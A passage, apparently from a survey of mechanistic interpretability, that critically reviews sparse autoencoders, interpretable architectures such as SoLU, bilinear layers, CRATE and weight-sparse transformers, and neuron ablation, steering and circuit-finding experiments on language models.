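Researchers can also replace the real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. With 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. With 131,072 features, they kept 94.5%. These percentages make the reconstruction look better than it is, because the comparison is with a model that has no MLP layer. They note that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similar figures. The part of the activations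 that the reconstruction misses is a practical problem for anyone tracing a circuit, and it doesn't arise when working with neurons.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were often active and others very rarely, as in real models. Four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most often active. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest feature activations, recovered 43%.

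When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three methods recovered almost none, although those three still explained about 67% of the variance. The directions could therefore be recovered, but the reconstruction score alone would not have shown that three methods had missed them. Real activations may be easier or harder to split than random directions in such a small space, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The tendency to miss rare features probably does carry over, because a feature that is rarely active contributes little to the average error.

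Explained variance can be high even when activations are not split into sums of features. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes a weekend experiment that replaced each activation vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* raises a more basic objection, that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for its activations. If so, a dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly from parts that are not the features the model uses.

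The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and suggest that small dictionaries summarise a finer set of true features. If so, the size matters less than it seems, because a researcher can choose the level of detail. But the number of features still depends as much on the SAE as on the model, and a statement such as "the model has a feature for base64" is incomplete without the dictionary's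 size.

Shafran and colleagues offer evidence that some of this structure exists in the model itself. When they factorised their groups again into fewer groups, features for single days merged into broader ones, such as the weekend. The merged features had neurons in common. Splitting may therefore reflect a real hierarchy, even if the level an SAE captures is arbitrary.

### Practical tasks and the defence of SAEs

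If SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, they should help with tasks outside interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). They expected a probe on a few SAE features to be unaffected by accidental patterns in the training examples, and so to work better on new kinds of jailbreak.

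Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. One possible cause was that the SAEs' training data contained no real conversations with the model. Further training on conversations helped but closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original stream, so the SAE had discarded some information relevant to harmful intent.

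After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by another group, describes a similar experience in which early gains from SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

The results for steering with SAEs were also weak. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a model can follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A language model rates the answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for expressing the concept. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and prompting did best.

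Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels and a poor choice of features were largely to blame. They replaced descriptions written by a language model with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag with the feature that best predicted it and kept the 50 best matches per site, after removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

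With these changes, SAE steering in Gemma 2 came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train models to follow prompts. Their comparison with LoRA is not quite fair either, because the LoRA result comes from AxBench's original concepts rather than the tags. Tags such as "baseball" are probably easier to steer towards, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. Leaving out the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so features that the researchers chose by what activates them often did change the output in the expected way.

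Another possible remedy is to amplify several related features together. If an SAE has divided a concept among several features (feature splitting), amplifying one of them produces only part of the intended effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar directions improves steering.

Another defence of SAEs is that they serve a different purpose from probes. A probe finds only labelled concepts, and nobody would have labelled base64 that encodes ordinary text. Smith and colleagues accept this argument in part. They suggest that a model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case their SAE may have worked as intended. They also still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour. In their own project, they used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts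 differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probes too. They think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

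## Training models with activation functions that are easier to read

Researchers apply sparse autoencoders and factorisations to models that have already been trained. They can also change a model's design before training, hoping to make the neurons themselves easier to interpret. The best test is a controlled experiment, in which they train two models on the same data, with one difference in design, and compare the neurons. They also compare how well the two models predict text, because it is easy to build an interpretable model that predicts badly.

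### SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function, GELU, with one they call SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input sum of neuron $i$. The fraction is the softmax, which gives every neuron in the layer a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. Raising one neuron's input sum lowers the other neurons' shares, so a SoLU neuron's activation depends on the whole layer, whereas a GELU neuron's activation depends only on its own input sum.

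The table shows two made-up patterns of input sums in a layer of four neurons. The last column shows the SoLU values after layer normalisation, which subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

| Input sums | GELU | SoLU | SoLU, then normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (2, 2, 2, 0) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 0) | (0.64, 0.64, 0.64, 0) | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73) |

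SoLU keeps 95% of the single large value but cuts each of the three medium values to about a third of its size. Under the superposition hypothesis, a concept without its own neuron activates several neurons moderately, as in the second row. SoLU shrinks these moderate activations, so training should favour giving a concept its own neuron.

Models with SoLU alone predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a layer normalisation after SoLU fixed this. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with up to 50 billion parameters, and with this change every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Training was less than 1% slower.

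Three of the researchers compared the neurons by rating 60 from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. With 240 neurons of each kind, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

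In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%. The difference is about five neurons out of 60 and could be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. Its share was about halfway between the other two, so part of the improvement may come from the normalisation.

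The SoLU models also helped the researchers explore the first layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found one neuron each for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of these neurons responded to the English word. In late layers they found neurons that help write out a word token by token. One activates on "st" and promotes "rag" as the next token, as in "stragglers".

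### What the normalisation lets through

The last column of the table shows why the normalisation may undo some of SoLU's effect. Before it, the first pattern is 3.4 times as long as the second (as a vector), but afterwards both have a length of 2. The softmax divides all the neurons in a layer by the same number, and normalisation cancels any such common factor:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

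The later layers therefore receive the same values as if the researchers had used $x\,e^x$ as the activation function, where neurons don't compete for shares. This function still strongly exaggerates differences between neurons on the same token. A neuron with an input sum of 4 gets about 15 times the value of one with a sum of 2, before the normalisation subtracts the mean.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the normalisation allows superposition to return. In their account, some concepts get their own neurons and dominate when they are present. Others remain spread over many neurons as small values, which the normalisation enlarges when no dominant concept is present. To check for this, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before. The check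 was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one neuron.

If the account is correct, the rating study overstates how much of the model became readable. The raters saw the values before normalisation, while the rest of the model uses the values after it. They also saw only strong activations, which SoLU is designed to make cleaner, and a design that cleans up only those will still score well. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues write that this has made them more pessimistic about the rating.

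"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the recovery in performance after normalisation was added as evidence for superposition, since the model improved once it could spread concepts over neurons again. This evidence is weak, because normalisation often makes training easier for other reasons, and the researchers originally added it to fix the scale of the activations.

### Bilinear layers

The activation function is also what makes it hard to work out a layer's behaviour from its weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, therefore removed it. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies $\text{Swish}(g)$ by $u$, while a neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies $g$ by $u$ directly:

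$$a = (w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x) = x^{\top} Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{gate}} w_{\text{in}}^{\top} + w_{\text{in}} w_{\text{gate}}^{\top}\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ holds a fixed coefficient for every pair of entries in the residual stream. For the made-up neuron from the first section, with $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 1, 1)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0, -1)$, the activation equals $x_1^2 + x_1x_2 - x_2x_3 - x_3^2$. On the token with stream vector (2, 1, −1), the activation is 6.

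An eigenvector of $Q$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so. Because $Q$ is symmetric, its eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular, and the activation splits into separate terms:

$$x^{\top} Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The made-up neuron has two nonzero terms. One has an eigenvalue of 1.22 and the direction (0.91, 0.41, −0.09), and the other has −1.22 and (−0.09, 0.41, 0.91). On the same token they contribute 6.57 and −0.57, which add to 6. The two terms are the detectors, one for each pole, that an ordinary gated neuron only approximates. But squaring removes the sign, so the opposite stream vector, (−2, −1, 1), also gives 6. The SwiGLU version of the neuron gave only 0.72 for that vector, because its gate was negative.

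Researchers can analyse a whole layer in the same way. They choose an output direction $r$, such as the unembedding row for a word, and add up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by how far the neuron pushes the stream along $r$:

$$Q_r = \sum_i (r \cdot w_{\text{out},i})\,Q_i$$

The eigenvectors of $Q_r$ are the input directions that matter most for $r$. They usually combine many neurons, so this method makes the layer easier to read but not its individual neurons. In principle, the method also needs no text. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, gives this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders.

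The clearest results come from small image models. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. They were similar across models trained from different random initializations, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. But the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image when the model was trained without added noise.

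In deeper language models, Pearce and colleagues didn't know in advance which output directions to choose, so they took them from sparse autoencoders, which made the analysis depend on a dataset. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they examined a feature that activates on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Features for negation and features that promote negative words activate it together, but neither kind activates it alone. So when the text so far suggests a negative word and "not" appears, the layer promotes positive words instead. Two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

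Pearce and colleagues selected this example by hand, but they also tested many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on tokens where the feature was active. These results vary with the quality of the autoencoder. In one test, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed its reconstruction error.

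A bilinear model of about 30 million parameters performed slightly worse than a SwiGLU model when both were trained on the same amount of data, with a loss of 1.337 compared with 1.321. The SwiGLU model matched the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU, because the bilinear layers ran faster.

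### CRATE

CRATE and weight-sparse transformers mainly change how neurons are connected, not the activation function. They also change several other things, so it is harder to tell which change causes a difference in the neurons.

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, build sparse coding into the model instead of adding an autoencoder afterwards. In CRATE, a matrix $D$ replaces the input and output weights of the MLP layer. Each neuron has one column of $D$, which serves as both its input weights and its output vector. The layer looks for a few activations whose weighted columns add up to its input $z$. It starts with all activations at zero and updates them twice:

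$$A \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\big(A + \eta\,D^{\top}(z - DA) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

The difference $z - DA$ is the part of the input that the activations don't yet account for, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ pushes small activations to zero. Suppose two neurons have the columns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input is (2, 0), $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first update gives activations of 1.9 and 1.5, since both columns resemble the input. Together these activations overshoot the input, so the second update lowers them to 0.7 and 0, leaving only the neuron that fits the input better active. The real model uses a step size of 0.1, so the competition between the neurons is weaker.

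CRATE also skips the usual step of adding the layer's input to its output, and it simplifies the attention layers. The 12-layer version has about two-thirds as many parameters as GPT-2.

Bai and Ma compared the two designs at five depths, training both on the same data. The table gives the neurons' average simulation scores (correlations between predicted and real activations), multiplied by 100.

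| Layers | CRATE, top-and-random | GPT-2, top-and-random | CRATE, random-only | GPT-2, random-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Bai and Ma report an improvement of up to 103%, in the random-only score at six layers. But every correlation in the table is below 0.1, so the descriptions predict very little in either design. GPT-2 scores higher with one layer, and the top-and-random scores are nearly equal with 12 layers. Small models with 7 billion parameters produced the descriptions and simulations, which probably lowered all the scores.

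CRATE's larger advantage on random passages may partly reflect how often the neurons fire. Although CRATE was designed to have sparse activations, its activations are denser than GPT-2's, which may put GPT-2 at a disadvantage when the test uses only five random passages.

CRATE also predicts text worse than GPT-2. With three layers, its loss was 3.46, compared with 3.11 for a three-layer GPT-2 and 3.23 for a two-layer one. Bai and Ma checked whether poorer prediction alone could explain the scores. A CRATE model halfway through training had a higher loss than the finished one but a lower simulation score, so a worse model isn't automatically easier to interpret. CRATE's smaller size doesn't seem to explain the scores either, because the 12-layer CRATE scored higher than a six-layer GPT-2 with almost the same number of parameters.

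### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary MLP layer, every neuron has a nonzero weight for almost every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which nearly all weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The neurons still use GELU, but a further step keeps only the largest quarter of the activations.

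A neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. Its connections are also practical to trace, because there may be only a dozen. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it when the activations of all other components were replaced with their averages. They compared sparse and ordinary models with similar loss rather than similar size, and found that the sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer connections.

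The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and includes two MLP neurons. One neuron activates on opening quotation marks, both single and double, and the other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

For nested lists, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction held on text they had not used to find the explanation.

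Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits can produce ones the full model doesn't use. Drori searched for a circuit that does a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found one with about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten.

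In another test, the full model correctly chose between "him" and "her" on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender. Many of the circuits the search found failed on nearly all of these prompts. Some components also had a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. Drori blames the search method and concludes that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. But the 16-fold difference depends on a similar search, so it is unclear how much of that difference would remain with a stricter search. Drori replaced activations with zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse.

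### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and record where the model's predictions change, instead of searching for circuits. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify these places, such as one that checks whether the token is *import* or *from*.

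The researchers score a function by removing a weight, restoring it only where the function applies, and measuring how much of the increase in loss disappears. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, those places account for 90% of the effect. The researchers also test restoring the weight only at the other places. If that leaves an increase of 0.0009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, which is 90% here. They call a weight interpretable if its best function scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

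The next table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on new text. The stricter test requires a reliably high average over ten samples.

| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, ordinary | 5.0% | 0.4% |

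Drori's two models are the best-controlled comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The other two models were trained on different kinds of text. The difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is large, but about 90% of the nonzero weights in Drori's sparse model still failed. Some of those weights may have a clear role that a short function of nearby tokens can't express.

The test also favours sparse models in one respect, because an ordinary model spreads its computation over far more weights, and removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure. In Pythia, about half of the variation in scores came from the choice of text. An ordinary model's individual weights may therefore be unreadable even if many of its neurons are readable.

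A neuron's weights can show more detail than its activations. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model activates mostly on numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. These findings describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

### Cost at scale and ordinary models

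SoLU is the only one of these designs with results from a model with tens of billions of parameters trained from scratch. It barely reduced performance at that size, but its benefit to interpretability had also become too small to distinguish from chance in the rating study. The bilinear and CRATE comparisons used much smaller models, so the effect of these designs on performance at scale is uncertain. However, Pearce and colleagues cite earlier experiments on larger models in which bilinear layers performed only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

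Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current hardware multiplies full matrices much faster than sparse ones. Many neurons also die during training. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the leading ones. In a separate note, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside that the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

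Researchers could still use readable models to learn about ordinary ones, if both kinds learn similar things. Some evidence suggests they do. The word-related neurons in the early layers of SoLU models resemble those that Voita and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues later found in OPT and GPT-2. The long lists that caused errors in Gao and colleagues' sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. But the ordinary models may not average over brackets in the same way, since long lists could cause errors for other reasons.

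A more direct approach is to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the Swish function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training with Swish left in. The gap was still shrinking, so longer training might reduce it further. However, the conversion changes the model, so the new model's eigenvectors may not describe what the original computed.

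Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, which they left unchanged. They added "bridges", small trained maps that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used hand-picked signals in a very small model. The bridges are also a form of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's residual stream as the features, so they may miss part of what the ordinary model computes.

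## Switching neurons off and pushing them up as a test of the statistics

A neuron that is active on French text may have little to do with how the model predicts French. Later layers may not use what the neuron adds to the residual stream, another neuron may cancel it, or several others may add the same thing. The neuron's activations look the same in each case, so recording them on more text can't show whether the neuron affects the model's predictions. To test this, researchers change the activation while the model runs and compare the output with an unchanged run on the same text. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the change in activation must have caused any change in the output.

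The experiments that deactivated language-specific neurons were tests of this kind. Dalvi and colleagues also ran such tests on their translation models, and the results partly disagreed with the probes' rankings. But interventions introduce their own errors, which depend on the value that replaces the real activation.

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and steering

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. The table shows how far each moves the activations of three made-up neurons.

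| Made-up neuron | Normal activations | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | −10 on 1%, none on the rest | −9.9 on 1%, +0.1 on the rest |
| Constant | 2 on every token | −2 on every token | None |
| Switch | 10 on half the tokens, 0 on the rest | −10 on half, none on the rest | −5 on half, +5 on the rest |

Zero ablation and mean ablation give nearly the same result for the detector. The constant neuron's activation is never zero, so zero ablation gives the later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training. That alone may make the predictions worse. Arora and colleagues mention this risk and use mean ablation in their main experiments.

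Mean ablation has the opposite weakness. It leaves the constant neuron unchanged, so that neuron looks useless however much the model relies on it. It also sets the switch to 5 on every token, a value the later layers never otherwise receive. The average also depends on the dataset. If a researcher computes a French neuron's average on French text, mean ablation leaves the neuron about as active as before.

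A small effect from either method doesn't prove that the neuron is unimportant. If two neurons have the same function, removing one may not change the prediction, even though removing both makes it much worse.

Steering forces a neuron's activation up or down. Arora and colleagues multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, so that 0 switches the neuron off, 2 doubles its activation and −1 reverses the sign. Multiplication has almost no effect where the neuron is nearly inactive, so the text still determines where the neuron acts. Other researchers add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream at a chosen strength, regardless of the text. This tests what the vector can do, but not when the neuron would normally add it.

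The website *Neuron Persona Library* has results from pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, the model was asked "Who are you?" twice, once with the neuron's output vector added to the stream and once with it subtracted. Each push started at 1.25 times the length of a typical stream vector and was reduced, to a minimum of 0.5 times, if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

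These pushes are probably far larger than what one neuron normally adds, so the replies are weak evidence about the neuron's role in ordinary text. Other vectors of the same length might also produce some strange answers. A language model classified the replies, and no person has checked its labels. Of 580 clear cases rerun with the prompts batched in three different ways, 536 gave the same result.

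The effect of pushing a neuron up can reverse as the push gets larger. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, describes a neuron that slightly raises the score of "Austin" relative to "the" as the next word. Small upward pushes increased the difference between the two scores by 0.1 to 0.15. Ablating the neuron and pushing it far in either direction each reduced the difference sharply. A researcher who tried only a large upward push would have concluded that the neuron suppresses "Austin".

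Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they aren't evidence of how often neurons' output vectors do. But they prove that a direction can have different effects at different strengths. Steering a neuron is more convincing evidence when the push stays within the neuron's normal range and a weaker push has a weaker version of the same effect.

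### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Intervening on one neuron at a time can miss a group that works together, so Arora and colleagues tested sets of neurons. They looked for the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "are" gets a higher score than "is" after "The parents". Some of their sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

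Their measure, $m$, is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the same verb in the wrong number. To test a circuit, they mean-ablate everything outside it and see how much of this difference remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

They also ablate the circuit and keep the rest. The same formula with $m(\text{circuit ablated})$ in place of $m(\text{circuit only})$ gives what they call completeness, which should be close to zero. Suppose $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.7 without it. Faithfulness is then $3.3/3.5$, or 0.94, and completeness is $0.2/3.5$, or 0.06. If neurons outside the circuit could do the same job, completeness would be much higher, so this measure detects duplicates that single ablations miss.

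Ablating every neuron separately would take far too long. Arora and colleagues instead estimated each neuron's effect from a pair of sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent":

$$\text{attribution} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the two sentences. The attribution is large only if the activation depends on whether the subject is singular or plural and the change in activation affects the verb. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest attributions over 300 pairs, and the researchers tested it on 40 new pairs.

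The derivative is accurate only for small changes. A common remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several steps between $a'$ and $a$, but this is slow and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP computes the derivative on a simplified copy of the model that fixes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation and the factor $1/(1+e^{-g})$ in Swish at their values for the current text.

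RelP also halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as a gated neuron does. For a product $gu$, multiplying $g$ by the derivative with respect to $g$ gives $gu$, and the same holds for $u$, so without halving the product would be counted twice. The simplifications can lead to a poor choice of neurons, but they can't make a poor circuit look good, because the final tests use the original model.

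With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The paper's abstract gives the number needed to control agreement as around 100. The model has 458,752 neurons. The task also requires attention, because only attention can carry information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

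Building the circuits from the entries of the MLP layers' outputs would have made them about 100 times larger. Earlier comparisons had used these entries as "neurons", which made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues think the circuits would be larger because activations have a privileged basis and outputs don't. A neuron's output vector usually has nonzero values in all 4,096 entries of the stream, so representing what one neuron adds can take thousands of output entries.

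With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but RelP closed the gap. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The SAE circuits had one advantage because they could include the reconstruction error, which has no interpretation. However, the SAEs decomposed the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and an SAE trained on the neurons' activations might have produced smaller circuits.

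The choice of measure helps explain why so few neurons are enough. Neurons that raise the scores of "is" and "are" equally, including any that indicate that a verb should come next, have no effect on $m$. A short list of neurons is also far from a full explanation. When Arora and colleagues tested the connections among the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

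The core of such a circuit seems to be fairly stable during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looked in Pythia models for the smallest set of neurons at the subject's position that was at least 50% necessary and sufficient for agreement. In the one-billion-parameter model, this set had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all among the 42. At step 50,000 it had 41, including 20 of the 21. The paper concludes that agreement circuits become sparser with training, though in this model the number of neurons did not fall steadily.

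### Steering groups of neurons in a two-step question

Arora and colleagues also used steering to test neurons' written descriptions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used attribution to find 257 neurons, then chose 23 whose descriptions in Transluce's collection were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

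For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in the way the group's description suggested. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. Steering the sixth group, for the general concept of a state, did not change the top answer.

One neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a strong effect by itself. The researchers steered it on 50 questions of the same type and could make the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital.

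Large effects alone would not be very informative. In *do we need sparsity afterall*, changing the 100 neurons with the highest attributions moved a score by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. A reader objected that this was unsurprising, because a ranking by estimated effect will find influential neurons even if they mean nothing. The evidence from the Dallas question is stronger because the effects matched descriptions that Transluce wrote from other texts.

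But the 23 neurons are a favourable selection. The other 234 also had high attributions, and we can't tell from the experiment whether their descriptions are as accurate. The researchers also chose the steering strength separately for each group. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many neurons a model needs on each token

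Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations to measure how much of a model's computation depends on them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses experts for each token and a "shared" expert processes every token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of these neurons' activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

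The strongest 320 neurons differ from token to token, so this result doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. The average rise in loss could also come from large increases on a few tokens. If the original loss was 2, a rise of 2.9% is an average of 0.058 per token. That could be a small rise on every token, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and none on the others.

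Whether other models are equally sparse is the subject of a study by a group posting on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

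| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share falls by less than half, but the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the count still rises 20-fold. Part of this rise may come from setting the limit as a fixed percentage of the loss, which is stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. A 2.9% increase is 0.087 when the loss is 3 and 0.058 when it is 2.

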